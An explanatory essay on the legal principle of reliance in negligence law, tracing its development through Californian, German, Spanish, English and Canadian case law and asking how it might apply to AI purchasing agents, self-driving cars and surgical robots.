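# When an AI agent may rely on other agents behaving lawfully

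## The legal rule and the question it raises for AI agents

The principle of reliance is a legal rule that lets a person assume that others will obey the law and take due care, unless there is reason to think otherwise. German-speaking lawyers call it the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, also translated as "principle of trust". Courts developed it mainly for road traffic. A driver with a green light may cross a junction without first checking that every car on the side street will stop. If one runs the red light and hits her, her failure to expect it does not by itself make her careless.

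The rule is part of the law of negligence. A person is negligent when he takes less care than the law requires, and the required level is called due care. American courts mostly call it "reasonable" or "ordinary" care and measure it by what a sensible person would do in the same situation. In a civil case, a negligent person who causes harm generally has to pay for it. Many countries also punish negligent killing or injury as a crime, and much of the German and Spanish writing on the rule comes from criminal law. In both civil and criminal law, almost any accident looks avoidable if the people involved should have guarded against everybody else's mistakes. The rule limits how much of that guarding the law can require.

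Judges, lawmakers and scholars developed the rule for people. Software now buys goods, drives cars and operates other software with little human direction, and some of it deals with other software doing the same. No known statute or court decision applies the rule to such systems, so anyone who wants to apply it to them has to argue by analogy or propose new law.

### The rule in a Californian wording

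The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 411. Reliance on Good Conduct of Others* (2025), a standard instruction that judges read to juries in civil negligence trials, states the rule compactly. Under it, "every person has a right to expect" that everyone else will use reasonable care. Where the facts call for it, the judge adds a right to expect that others "will not violate the law". The right ends if the person relying on others "knows, or should know, that the other person will not use reasonable care" or, when the judge includes the optional wording, that the other person will break the law.

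Anyone can hold this right. It requires no licence, no contract and no earlier acquaintance with the other party, so it works between strangers.

Reasonable care and obedience to law usually go together, but not always. A driver can obey every traffic sign and still carelessly fail to notice a child at the kerb, and a driver whose licence expired last week breaks the law but may still drive well. People may rely on others for care and lawfulness, but for nothing more. The Spanish criminal lawyer Feijóo Sánchez explains in *El principio de confianza como criterio normativo de imputación* that if the law protected whatever confidence people place in each other, it would favour optimists. It therefore protects only the confidence that others will do their duty. A driver may rely on another driver to wait at a red light, but not to be generous.

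In the condition that ends the right, "knows" refers to what the relying person has actually noticed, and "should know" adds what he would have noticed with ordinary care, so he cannot keep the right by looking away. The right can also end in the middle of an event, as in *Shivers v. Van Loben Sels*, a California case that the appeal judge Ashburn quotes with approval in *Bogner v. Eubanks*. A man was driving at a lawful speed on a through highway, and traffic on the crossing roads faced stop signs. He could assume that a car on a side road would stop until he knew, or should have known, that it was going to ignore its sign. He then had to respond to the danger as a prudent driver would.

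In the older case law that the Judicial Council of California cites, the right means only that a person is not negligent for assuming that others will do their duty. It does not protect him from harm if they fail to, and it does not oblige him to trust anyone. A driver with a green light may still slow down and look. The same case law denies the right to a person who is not using ordinary care himself.

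*Bogner* depended on that last condition. On a sunny afternoon in August 1953, Michael Bogner got off a streetcar in Los Angeles, walked to the corner, looked east and saw no cars. By his own account, he then stepped into the marked crosswalk on a green light. He did not look east again, and about five steps out he was hit by a truck carrying five tons of sand and cement. The truck driver said that the light turned amber only as he passed it and that Bogner lunged off the kerb outside the crosswalk. The jury believed enough of Bogner's version to award him damages. The defence appealed solely over the trial judge's instruction that a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk has a right to assume that drivers will take proper care.

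Ashburn found this sentence correct but incomplete. Every traveller relies on the care of others countless times a day, and "without such reliance travel would slow down almost to a standstill". But the sentence left out the pedestrian's own duty of care, an omission that appeal courts had repeatedly criticised. The verdict survived because other instructions covered that duty. One warned the jurors that nobody is justified in "ignoring obvious danger although it is created by another's misconduct". So although Bogner had a right to assume that drivers would stop, whether he should have looked east a second time was still a question of fact for the jury.

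### From mistrust to trust

German courts started from the opposite rule. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court until 1945, regarded cars as dangerous devices and expected drivers to anticipate misconduct by everyone else on the road. Drivers could trust others only where right-of-way rules applied, and even then the particular circumstances could rule it out (Arimón Monblan 2024, *El Principio de Confianza en el Derecho Penal Económico*). This general duty of mistrust lasted until the mid-1930s. Germany adopted a new national traffic code in 1934, and in a judgment of 29 January 1938 the Reichsgericht recognised a general principle that drivers may rely on others to follow the traffic rules.

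Kirschbaum (1980), in *Der Vertrauensschutz im deutschen Straßenverkehrsrecht*, dates the change earlier, placing the end of what he calls the "mistrust axiom" at the beginning of the 1930s. He starts from the "front-garden judgment" of 13 February 1931, which set off a dispute among lawyers. The two dates are compatible if the earlier judgment opened the question and the later one settled it. Either way, much of the change took place under National Socialist rule and carried some of that period's ideas. Gülde, an early advocate of the principle, presented trust among road users as an expression of national community and discipline. After the war the Federal Court of Justice kept the principle but justified it on more ordinary grounds, namely that a driver cannot normally foresee that others will break the rules and that traffic has to flow.

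In the 1960s, some German writers wanted to abolish the new rule, others wanted to narrow it, and there was a debate over whether the law could require defensive driving. Kirschbaum, who reviewed the relevant decisions published in one traffic law journal between 1954 and 1978, framed the problem as how much "healthy mistrust" the law can require without paralysing traffic. He also noticed that most of the pages in legal commentaries dealt with cases in which drivers may *not* rely on others, and he wondered whether a rule with so many exceptions could be called a "principle". His doubt is reasonable, and it matters to anyone who hopes to give an AI agent the rule in one sentence.

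Spain followed a similar path some decades later. In early traffic cases, its courts also expected drivers to allow for other people's violations. The Supreme Court first invoked the principle on 11 November 1963, in a case about a motorcyclist who had collided with an oncoming car as it turned left across his lane. The court reasoned that a duty of care strict enough to make traffic absolutely safe would bring it to a complete halt. Ashburn had made much the same argument in Los Angeles.

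Other countries have their own versions. Swiss courts apply the principle on the road and in medicine. Austria's road traffic code, *§ 3 StVO 1960* (JUSLINE, 1960), requires constant caution and mutual consideration from everyone, but allows each road user to trust that others, except people such as children, will follow the traffic rules. Austria's Supreme Court, OGH (1994), treats that permission as a limit on the duty of care itself. Japanese lawyers widely accept the principle but have left the conditions for using it vague, according to 森川 (2022), *過失犯における他者に対する信頼許容の根拠とその判断構造*, a doctoral thesis from Kansai University. The conditions are vaguest where several people cause harm through joint work.

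Bautista Pizarro (2017), in *Das erlaubte Vertrauen im Strafrecht*, traces the principle's extension from road traffic to joint work, first in medicine and then in product liability and construction projects. A surgeon concentrates on the operation and relies on the anaesthetist to look after the anaesthesia. In construction, the question may be whether a builder can rely on an engineer's calculations, and in manufacturing, whether a manufacturer can rely on the maker of a component. The principle has also come up in relation to company boards. Arimón Monblan reports that in 2010 the Spanish Supreme Court considered whether directors who had seen signs of a colleague's criminal conduct had to step in or could go on trusting him.

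The rule was extended from roads to teams, where people rely on each other under different conditions. Drivers meet as strangers for a few seconds and cannot ask each other anything, while colleagues have time to check, and some have a supervisory duty, that is, a duty to select, instruct and monitor others. Feijóo Sánchez still sees one general principle of law in all these cases, which arises as soon as a norm binds at least two people. In his example, someone approaching a crossing sees the other driver as a responsible participant who respects the rules, rather than as an individual with a name and surname. This is one scholar's position, not settled law. It also assumes citizens who recognise one another as equals, so applying it to software needs further argument.

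### An order for parts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying, driving or running software, with limited human direction. A chatbot might recommend a supplier and leave the user to buy, but an agent can place the order and send the money itself. In a multi-agent setting, several agents act, and the result for each depends on what the others do. The agents may have different owners with different interests. Each agent has a provider, which develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which puts it to use, though one company can be both.

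Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy parts for the machines it makes. The purchasing agent finds a supplier with the right parts in stock at a good price. The supplier sells through its own AI agent, and the two agents have never dealt with each other. The supplier's agent confirms the order and asks for payment.

The purchasing agent can pay at once, which is quick and costs nothing extra. Or it can pay through escrow, where a third party holds the money and passes it to the supplier only when the parts have arrived as ordered. Escrow takes time and carries a fee, and a supplier with plenty of other customers may prefer to sell to one of them.

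In this deal, the purchasing agent is the relying agent, which must decide whether to assume another's compliance, and the supplier's agent is its counterpart. Compliance means doing what the applicable law requires, which here is delivering the parts described in the contract. Defection means failing to comply, for example by taking the money and shipping nothing, or by knowingly passing off rejected parts as sound. It also includes breaking a cooperative arrangement in a way that harms another party, even where no law forbids it, as when two agents have informally agreed to warn each other of delays and one stops doing so. A defensive measure is a step that limits the harm of a defection, such as using escrow, checking the company register, testing a sample or refusing to deal. A warning sign is a concrete, perceptible fact which suggests that this particular counterpart will not comply,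 such as the supplier's agent asking for payment into an account in another firm's name.

The Californian wording only partly fits this deal. "Every person" includes the company, which is a person in law, but not the software that acts for it. "Knows, or should know" is also hard to apply. The odd account name may be in the purchasing agent's records though no employee has seen it, and a rule made for humans does not settle whether the company then knows about it.

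Not every failed purchase is a matter of negligence. If the parts never arrive, the company can claim against the supplier for breach of contract, and its own caution will usually matter little to that claim. Caution matters more when somebody else blames the company for trusting the supplier. For example, a part may break and injure a customer, who then argues that the company should have checked what it was buying. That is closer to the usual setting of CACI No. 411. The Judicial Council of California quotes a 2017 decision that describes this setting as a lawsuit against a defendant for failing to prevent harm that a third party caused. The company may also have to explain to its owners or insurer why its agent paid a stranger without any protection.

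The order raises three questions. When may the purchasing agent assume that the supplier's agent will comply? When must it protect itself, for instance by using escrow, and when may it do so without being required to? If it assumes compliance and is wrong, who bears the loss: the company, the supplier, or a provider of either agent?

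## Being entitled to rely and expecting compliance

Whether the purchasing agent may assume that the supplier's agent will comply depends partly on what "assume" means. In ordinary speech, to assume something is to believe it, or at least not to doubt it. The principle of reliance, however, grants an entitlement to rely that does not depend on belief. A driver who distrusts most other drivers can still cross on a green light without being negligent. But she is negligent if she overlooks a lorry that is plainly not going to stop, even if she trusts other drivers completely.

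An older Californian jury instruction, at issue in the California Court of Appeal case *Koenig v. Coe* (1958), distinguishes the right to assume that others will do their duty from "a further right to rely and act on that assumption".

Clarence Coe, the defendant, assumed that another driver would stop, but an appeal court still overturned the verdict in his favor. On the night of 11 November 1955, he stopped his Jaguar at a four-way stop in open country in Los Angeles County. He saw a Buick 200 to 250 feet away, traveling at about 50 miles an hour, or 73 feet a second. He watched it for one to three seconds and did not notice it slow down. Coe pulled out and looked away for a moment, and the Buick ran its own stop sign and hit him. Juanita Koenig, a passenger in the Buick, sued Coe and lost at trial. The trial judge had refused to tell the jurors that the right to assume another person will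 do his duty ends once it is reasonably apparent that he will not. The appeal court reversed the judgment because a jury could have found that Coe should have realized the Buick would not stop.

### Trust, promises and the freedom to be careful

*Vertrauensgrundsatz* is also translated as "principle of trust", which suggests something more personal than the rule contains. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Someone who trusts another person depends on that person's goodwill and can feel betrayed if it fails, while someone who relies only on another's habits can be disappointed but not betrayed. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have upset their timetables without letting them down.

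A driver who counts on a stranger to stop at a red light fits neither description very well. She does not depend on his goodwill, since he may be stopping only because he fears a fine. But if he fails to stop, she has a complaint that Kant's neighbours lacked, because he had a duty to stop and she relied on it. The purchasing agent can likewise rely on the supplier's duty to deliver what it sold, without deciding whether the supplier's agent means well or whether software can mean well at all.

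Lawyers also speak of reliance when someone acts on another person's word. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), an advertising agency took on commitments for a client because the client's bank had given a favourable reference, and lost money when the client failed. The House of Lords accepted that a bank can owe a duty of care to people who rely on such a statement, though a disclaimer protected this bank. Such reliance supports a claim against the speaker. The principle of reliance usually serves instead as a defence to a charge of carelessness, and it doesn't require the parties to have communicated. Both kinds of reliance may arise in the parts order. If the supplier's agent states that a bracket will carry 200 kilograms, the company can hold the supplier to that figure. The company can also assume that the brackets are not factory rejects, though nobody has mentioned rejects.

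The entitlement to rely also does not oblige anyone to trust, so the company may put every order through escrow. *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz*, a German criminal law text from the University of Bonn, does describe how the right to trust becomes a duty to mistrust when there are signs of trouble.

### What protection is worth

A purchasing agent that cared only about money could ignore the entitlement and weigh the expected loss on each order against the cost of preventing it. Let *p* be the probability that the counterpart defects, *L* the loss that a defensive measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of that measure, including delay and any risk of losing the deal. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*, so the agent should rely on the counterpart when *pL* is less than *C*.

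Suppose the order is worth 500 euros, and escrow costs 2 euros and would save the whole sum if the supplier cheated. Escrow is then worth its cost only if the risk of cheating is above 2/500, or 0.4%. If one supplier in a thousand cheats, the risk is 0.1% and the expected loss is 50 cents, so the agent should pay at once without escrow.

The answer is the same for repeated orders. A company that places 10,000 such orders should expect about ten thefts, costing 5,000 euros in total, while escrow for all the orders would cost 20,000 euros. The company therefore does better to pay immediately, even though someone will almost certainly steal from it.

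Now the supplier's agent asks for payment into an account in another firm's name. Suppose that cheats make this request 20 times as often as honest suppliers. Before the request, the odds that the supplier was a cheat were 1 to 999. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%. The expected loss rises to nearly 10 euros, so the agent should pay the 2 euros for escrow. A sign only about four times as common among cheats would have been enough to raise the risk to the 0.4% threshold. Even after the request, 98 in 100 suppliers who make it are honest, so the agent can use escrow without accusing the supplier of cheating.

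For an AI counterpart, both the "one in a thousand" and the "20 times" would need separate evidence. Even with accurate probabilities, the rule can fail if the agent counts the wrong losses. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar rule that is familiar to American lawyers. Under his rule, the barge's owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its gravity. Hand counted harm to other people, which a purchasing agent built to save its owner's money may leave out.

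Suppose that in one order in a thousand, a rejected part breaks and injures a customer, at a cost of 100,000 euros, and that a 40-euro sample test would catch the fault. The test is worth doing because it prevents an expected harm of 100 euros. If the agent counts only the 500 euros that the company would spend on new parts, the expected saving is 50 cents, and the agent skips the test.

### Where the calculation and the entitlement part

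The calculation and the entitlement agree about the 500-euro order, both before and after the odd request, but they differ when the stakes change. If the order rises to 50,000 euros, with no warning sign and with escrow still at 2 euros, the expected loss is 50 euros, and only a careless buyer would pay at once. Yet the supplier has not changed, and on the plain wording of the Californian rule the company may still expect the supplier to obey the law.

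If the order is for only 50 euros and the account name is odd again, the expected loss is about 1 euro. Paying at once then makes financial sense, even though the odd name means the agent is no longer entitled to rely on the supplier behaving lawfully. Losing that entitlement does not make the payment negligent. The company can no longer defend itself by saying that the supplier had a duty to behave, but it can still argue that 2 euros was too much to spend to avoid an expected loss of 1 euro.

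Speeding is a harder test because it is illegal but common. At night, a driver is waiting to turn from a side road onto a road with a 50 km/h limit. She sees headlights 100 metres away and cannot judge their speed. Her turn takes six seconds. A car at the limit would reach her in 7.2 seconds, but a car doing 70 would reach her in just over five. If three in ten drivers on this road do 70, then by the calculation she should wait unless waiting would be almost a third as bad for her as a crash, which it never is.

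The entitlement to rely allows her to go, because the danger comes only from someone else's offence and she has no sign that this driver is committing it. If she could see the car's speed, as Coe could, she would have to act on what she saw. The University of Bonn text takes the same position for German roads. Even a road user who knows from experience that many people ignore traffic rules may plan on correct behaviour unless she has particular grounds to expect otherwise. But German lawyers recognise an exception for frequent violations, which shows that they too have found this position hard to maintain in full.

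### *Upson* and the follies people commonly commit

The House of Lords gave the best-known rejection of that position in *London Passenger Transport Board v. Upson* (1949). Commercial Motor's *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings* gives the facts. A taxi had stopped in Baker Street with its wheels just on a pedestrian crossing. Annie Upson walked out in front of it while the lights favoured the traffic. A bus came up on the taxi's outer side, and the taxi blocked the view, so Upson and the bus driver could not see each other in time.

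Mrs Upson won at trial and again in the Court of Appeal, where Lord Greene, the Master of the Rolls, dissented. According to Commercial Motor's *When Pedestrians Must Pay*, he thought that a driver could assume that pedestrians would follow the Highway Code and obey the lights, subject to an ordinary duty of care. In his view, a driver may know that people sometimes do foolish things without having a duty to expect them. Commercial Motor's *Passing Comments* (1947) reports the majority's view that a driver who cannot see the whole crossing should go slowly enough to stop.

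In the Lords, several judges attacked Greene's premise. Lord Uthwatt accepted that a driver need not anticipate every kind of folly, but thought the driver could not ignore what he had learned from experience about "the form those follies commonly take". Lord du Parcq wrote that a driver may never assume that people will not do what he knows from experience and common sense they are likely to do. The bus driver had admitted in cross-examination that Londoners habitually crossed against the lights.

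Du Parcq had reasoned similarly shortly before in *Grant v. Sun Shipping*, a Scottish appeal. According to Lloyd's Law Reports (1947), a dock labourer came back from lunch to find his deck in darkness. Ship repairers had finished work and left, and the lamps lay face down on the far side of the hold. He walked straight across the hatch to reach them, but somebody had left it uncovered and he fell into the hold. Lawyers remember the case for Du Parcq's statement that a prudent man guards against other people's negligence "when experience shows such negligence to be common".

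The gap between these speeches and the Californian right to expect lawful conduct is narrower than it looks. No law forbade Mrs Upson to cross against the light, so the driver was relying on pedestrians to be sensible, not to obey the law. A regulation also required him to approach at a speed that would let him stop, unless he could see that nobody was on the crossing. Uthwatt remarked that he did not need to decide the question of negligence.

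*Grant* is even less of a contrast. Du Parcq went on to say that where safety regulations exist and a ship's discipline can be expected to enforce them, he would not call a workman careless for assuming that others had complied. So in the same speech he required people to guard against common negligence and allowed a man in the dark to rely on the law. Enforcement made the difference, because it is a reason to think that breaches will be rare.

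The Californian right is less absolute than its wording suggests. The Judicial Council of California quotes the 2017 decision *People v. Elder*, in which the court reduced the rule to a test of foreseeability, under which a defendant is not responsible for a third party's negligence or crime unless it was foreseeable. If that is all the rule means, Uthwatt could have agreed with it.

English courts carried *Upson* further. Commercial Motor's editorial *Safety Run Wild* (1959) furiously criticises *Lang v. London Transport Executive*, in which a motorcyclist ignored a "Slow" sign, rode out of a side road and was killed by a bus on the major road. The judge put a third of the blame on the bus driver, who knew that people sometimes shot out of side turnings and should have looked twice. The magazine complained that on this logic no driver could rely on a green light or even a policeman's signal,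 and preferred a Scottish decision that had let the driver on the main road rely on the sign. The "chaos on the roads of Britain" it predicted did not happen, but it was right that the reasoning has no obvious limit. Similar reasoning is still used. Mondaq's *How is relative culpability assessed when one party disobeys the road rules* reports a 2025 decision of the Personal Injury Commission in New South Wales, under which a road user can share the fault for failing to anticipate that someone else might break the rules.

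### Foreseeability or responsibility

Two readings of the principle underlie these cases. On the foreseeability reading, the principle describes what people can expect. Others mostly comply, so a person who plans on compliance is usually not overlooking a foreseeable danger. On the responsibility reading, it divides up the work of preventing harm. Each person answers for his own conduct, and others may leave his share of the work to him even when they suspect he will do it badly.

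Judges sometimes use both the responsibility reading and the foreseeability reading. The University of Bonn text discusses a case in which a landlord had stacked wallpaper scraps, carpet and wood by the stairs of a house under renovation. A pyromaniac noticed the pile through an open door at night and set it alight with a lighter. Seven people died. The higher regional court in Stuttgart refused to put the landlord on trial. It reasoned that everyone may rely on others not to commit crimes, because the law credits them with responsible conduct. It then held that the extent of a person's precautions depends on the objective probability that somebody will misuse the thing in question. Owners must therefore lock up guns and explosives, which are obvious targets for misuse, but need not keep cardboard out of arsonists' reach. The first step follows the responsibility reading and the second the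 foreseeability reading, and both helped the landlord.

The case for foreseeability is that negligence law is meant to prevent harm that people can see coming, and that nobody can honestly disregard what he knows. The bus driver knew that Londoners crossed without waiting, and slowing down would have delayed him by only a few seconds. Letting him drive on because Mrs Upson ought to have waited would treat her folly as a reason not to protect her. The foreseeability reading also explains warning signs without extra theory, since a warning sign is evidence that raises *p*.

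This reading may make the principle redundant. People already have no duty to guard against what they cannot foresee, so a rule repeating this adds little. The reading also weakens the principle as knowledge improves. A company with records of 10,000 orders can foresee about ten thefts. If foreseeing a breach were enough to end the entitlement to rely, good statistics would end it everywhere. In practice, the reading therefore needs a threshold, such as *C*/*L*, to set how much risk is too much.

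The speeding example is the best argument for the responsibility reading. If the waiting driver must allow for cars at 70 because three drivers in ten do 70, law-abiding people lose time because of the offence, and they lose more as more people offend. Speeding also becomes safer for speeders once everyone leaves room for them. Lord Atkinson wrote in *Toronto Railway v. King* (1908) that traffic depends on drivers assuming, more or less, that others will observe the rules. Ashburn made the same argument decades later. A green light is useful because it settles who goes first, whatever the drivers think of each other.

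On this reading, it is hard to distinguish a general statistic from a sign about a particular person. According to the University of Bonn text, there is no entitlement to rely on recognisably very old pedestrians, and a crime-prone location can be a ground for mistrust. Both are statistics about a group or a place, not facts about what a particular pedestrian or passer-by will do. If a pedestrian's age counts, it is not obvious why the known habits of Londoners, or of drivers on a particular road, should not count too.

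The Supreme Court of Canada's *British Columbia Electric Railway Company Limited v. Farrer* (1955) shows how much such details matter. Ernest Farrer, waiting to cross a Vancouver street, saw a trolley bus standing at its stop 30 feet before the intersection. When his signal changed to "Walk", he stepped out without looking at the bus again, and it hit him. The driver, who had glanced at a passenger's quarter in the tray, could not say what colour the light had been when he entered the intersection. The trial judge found Farrer entirely free of fault, reasoning that another look would have been prudent but that failing to take one was not negligent.

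Four of the five Supreme Court judges disagreed and put 20% of the fault on Farrer. Justice Rand endorsed the speeches in *Upson*. Justice Locke also put Farrer's share at 20%, but insisted that if *Upson* conflicted with Atkinson's statement, Atkinson's was the law in Canada. They could agree on the result because Farrer had seen that the bus had a green light and might move off at any moment, and that danger was specific enough under either reading of the law.

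Justice Cartwright, who would have left Farrer blameless, offered the most useful compromise. He treated the other party's legal duty as a factor, "always important and often decisive", in deciding how carefully a person had to look. A glance may be enough if the law obliges the other driver to give way, but too little if it does not. He would not resolve any remaining doubt in favour of the person who broke the rule. This approach takes experience into account while making the offender carry more of the burden, and it fits the cases better than either reading alone.

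The choice also mattered more when courts could not divide the loss. In 1908 a victim whose own negligence contributed to an accident generally recovered nothing, and California kept that rule until 1975. Being entitled to rely could then mean recovering in full instead of getting nothing. A court that can split the damages 80 to 20 can expect some foresight from the victim and still make the offender pay for most of the harm. Criminal courts, where much of the German case law comes from, cannot split a conviction for negligent killing in this way, which may be one reason German writers defend the responsibility reading so firmly.

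### Two ways to build the purchasing agent

No court has had to choose between the readings for software, but an engineer can build either into the purchasing agent. An agent built on foreseeability estimates *p* for every order, using both general statistics and particular signs, and compares it with the threshold. An agent built on responsibility presumes compliance and looks for warning signs. It treats protection as obligatory only when it finds one, or should have found one. With escrow at 2 euros, the two agents would handle four orders as follows.

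| Order | Chance of defection | Expected loss | Built on foreseeability | Built on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 euros, nothing unusual | 0.1% | 0.50 euros | Pays at once | Pays at once |
| 50,000 euros, nothing unusual | 0.1% | 50 euros | Uses escrow | May pay at once |
| 500 euros, in a trade with many cheats | 3% | 15 euros | Uses escrow | May pay at once |
| 50 euros, account in another firm's name | 2% | 1 euro | Pays at once | Queries the account or uses escrow |

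The third order is the commercial equivalent of speeding. The foreseeability agent makes an honest supplier wait for payment because of how other suppliers behave. The responsibility agent doesn't impose that delay, but the company will lose money to dishonest suppliers more often.

A company can use different designs for different purposes. Where only its own money is at stake, it has no reason to ignore the threshold, because the law lets it be as cautious as it likes. Where a customer could be injured, it also has to consider that a court that followed *Upson* would ask what experience in the trade had taught. The company would have no answer if its agent had looked only for signs about the individual supplier.

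The designs also leave different records. If a foreseeability agent logs a 3% chance of fraud and then pays at once because the order is small, it has recorded that the company could foresee the fraud. That entry is evidence against the company in a court that reads the principle as a matter of foreseeability. If the court instead reads it as a division of responsibility, the entry matters only when the 3% came from something about this supplier.

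## Why the law lets people rely, and whether the reasons cover machines

Whether a company should design its purchasing agent around foreseeability or responsibility depends partly on why the law lets people rely on others to act lawfully. Judges and scholars give three main reasons: shared activities would stop if everyone guarded against every breach, each person answers for his own conduct and not for other people's, and the rule gives both sides a reason to take care. Lawyers developed all three with people in mind. Whether a reason also covers a machine may depend on whether the machine is relying or being relied on.

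### The standstill argument

Ashburn's remark that travel would slow down almost to a standstill compresses an argument with several steps:

1. The law permits driving, surgery and trade because they are worth their risks.
2. Someone else's breach can harm anyone who takes part, and nobody can rule that out.
3. To guard against every possible breach, a driver would have to stop at every green light and a surgeon would have to repeat the anaesthetist's work.
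4. If everyone did this, the activity would lose most of what made it worth permitting.
5. The law should not permit an activity and then demand a level of care that defeats it.

It follows that due care cannot include guarding against every breach. The argument limits how much guarding the law can demand in total, but it does not show which breaches people may ignore. Lord Uthwatt could have accepted all five steps and still expected the bus driver in *Upson* to slow down, since slowing at one obstructed crossing does not bring London to a halt.

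The argument also applies whatever the counterpart is, whether a driver, a bridge or a piece of software. If a company's agents place 10,000 orders and an employee has to recheck every confirmation from a supplier's software, the company might as well have placed the orders by hand. The argument therefore covers AI agents, but only as risks worth taking, like bridges, rather than as parties that owe anyone a duty.

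Steps 3 and 4 assume that guarding against unlawful behaviour is burdensome, which is less often true when the relying agent is a machine. A purchasing agent can look up every supplier in the company register within a second, and a self-driving car can watch all the side streets at once without getting tired. The law could require these checks without disrupting trade or traffic. Other precautions remain burdensome even for a fast machine. A car that brakes at every green light holds up the traffic behind it, and if the supplier's agent will not ship before payment while the purchasing agent will not pay before delivery, the sale cannot go ahead. The argument therefore supports entitling a machine to skip precautions that take time or obstruct others, but gives little support to entitling it to skip checks it can make quickly and without obstructing anyone.

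### Each person answers for their own conduct

The second argument starts from the premise that adults can choose right over wrong and adapt their conduct to the law, so the law may blame them when they do not. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) cites a 1952 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that every adult is capable of free and responsible moral self-determination. The argument also assumes that a breach by such a person is his own doing. If other people had to guard against it, they would bear part of his duty and might have to answer for the harm if they failed. The law should not shift a duty onto people who have done nothing to take it on. Each person may therefore rely on others to fulfil their own duties unless there is a special reason not to, such as a warning sign or a supervisory duty.

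This argument explains, as the standstill argument does not, why Austria's traffic code does not let drivers trust children to follow the rules. A small child cannot be held responsible for running into the road, and this separates children from adults more clearly than unpredictability does, since plenty of adults are unpredictable too. On that view, a machine looks more like the child than the adult.

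Gless and colleagues, who are criminal lawyers, reach this conclusion about robots by asking whether anyone could sensibly blame or punish one. A self-driving car can learn and choose between courses of action, but they think it has no conscience and doesn't understand rights and obligations. Its owner would pay any fine. Destroying the car might look like a death penalty to an onlooker, but it would mean nothing to a machine without a will to live. They were describing the robots of 2016 and expected that the question might have to be reopened.

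Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the inner capacities machines lack. He argues that responsibility is a status the law assigns, and that the law need not reserve it for beings with human psychology. The law should assign it where doing so serves the purpose of the field of law in question. Criminal law exists to uphold norms after someone has broken them. To explain this, he uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between expectations that people correct when events disappoint them, such as those based on a weather forecast, and expectations that they keep, blaming whoever disappointed them. When a self-driving car kills someone, we learn that the technology is worse than we thought. We still insist that such cars ought to brake for people, but we address that demand to those who designed, programmed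 and approved the car.

Fateh-Moghadam concludes that a learning AI system is not a responsible person on whom others may rely under the principle of reliance. He compares it to an animal, a source of danger that its keeper has to watch. He also warns against making robots responsible under criminal law, because the principle would then apply to them. The people behind a robot could say that they had been entitled to leave its share of the work to it, and so might take less care.

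He wrote that even the most modern learning systems do not decide by weighing reasons. That part of his case is dated, because AI agents now routinely read rules and give reasons for following them. Whether those written reasons drive what the agent does is a separate and harder question. The warning about humans escaping blame does not depend on the answer.

### Relying on the company behind the machine

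A relying party can avoid much of this by relying on a person or company that can be held responsible. This works well for the parts order because the supplier owes the parts no matter what software it uses to sell them, so the purchasing agent can treat the supplier's agent as simply a tool the supplier uses.

It works less well where the company behind the machine owes only due care. Suppose a provider designs, tests and monitors a self-driving taxi as well as anybody could, but the taxi runs a red light and hits a driver who was crossing on green. She was entitled to expect the provider to be careful, and it was, but her safety depended on how the taxi drove.

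Gless and colleagues accept a gap of this kind in exchange for having the machines. They use "operator" to mean the producer, the programmer and the owner together. They reject the argument that an operator is cleared of criminal negligence when the machine acts on its own. In their example, a zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable, since that is why he should have kept the cage shut. The opposite argument is that an operator who releases a learning machine can foresee that it may do harm, and so is responsible for whatever it does. That would amount to strict liability, meaning liability without carelessness, and they think it would drive useful robots off the market.

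Their middle course is to hold operators criminally liable only when they neglect reasonable measures of control. Operators must use the best available knowledge in building, programming and testing the machine, watch how it learns, and react at once to reports of harm. If they cannot explain or fix a series of malfunctions, they must withdraw it. Harm that happens anyway counts as a risk society has accepted. The standard is stricter for a toy than for a car, because a toy does less good. Weigend has since applied the same idea to corporate crime. *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) reports his view that a corporation should be criminally liable for a robot only if people acting for it were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot.

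All this concerns punishment, and a civil court could still make a careful operator pay damages. But the proposal shows how little a person is entitled to expect if she can expect things only of the humans. She may expect them to keep reasonable control of the machine, but that doesn't entitle her to expect the machine to act lawfully.

### De Snaijer and the certified robot

The most direct attempt to extend the principle to machines is Janneke de Snaijer's chapter *Trusting Robots*, in the volume that Gless and Whalen-Bridge introduce. De Snaijer examines how far Swiss criminal law should let a surgeon rely on a robot in the operating room. Surgeons may already rely on their human colleagues, but no Swiss statute or decision clearly states whether the principle covers robots. De Snaijer thinks it is safe to assume that it does not, because courts have applied it only to people and Swiss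 law cannot hold a robot criminally responsible. If a surgeon could leave part of her duty to the robot, nobody would answer for that part, a problem lawyers call a responsibility gap.

How much it matters depends on what the robot does. The DaVinci system moves only as the surgeon moves its joysticks and pedals, so de Snaijer treats its arms as an extension of the surgeon's hands and sees no legal puzzle. STAR, which stitches soft tissue, adjusts by itself when the tissue shifts and needs no human help in 60% of cases. CARLO cuts bone with a laser and uses sensors to check that the cut is going well. With robots like these, the surgeon plans the operation, then must watch and be ready to take over. She is not negligent if the robot cuts healthy tissue and even a careful surgeon could not have regained control in time. She must be able to judge whether the robot's warnings are right, and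 she needs a documented reason for overriding one. A surgeon is negligent in taking on a robot she cannot handle.

De Snaijer objects that the law makes the surgeon a guarantor for everything the robot does, even though its makers built it to be more precise than she is. Checking every small movement would take away the gain in speed and accuracy, and De Snaijer calls the expected vigilance superhuman. The surgeon must also treat her patient to the current medical standard. If a robot would operate more safely, operating by hand may itself breach that duty, so she risks liability whether or not she uses the robot.

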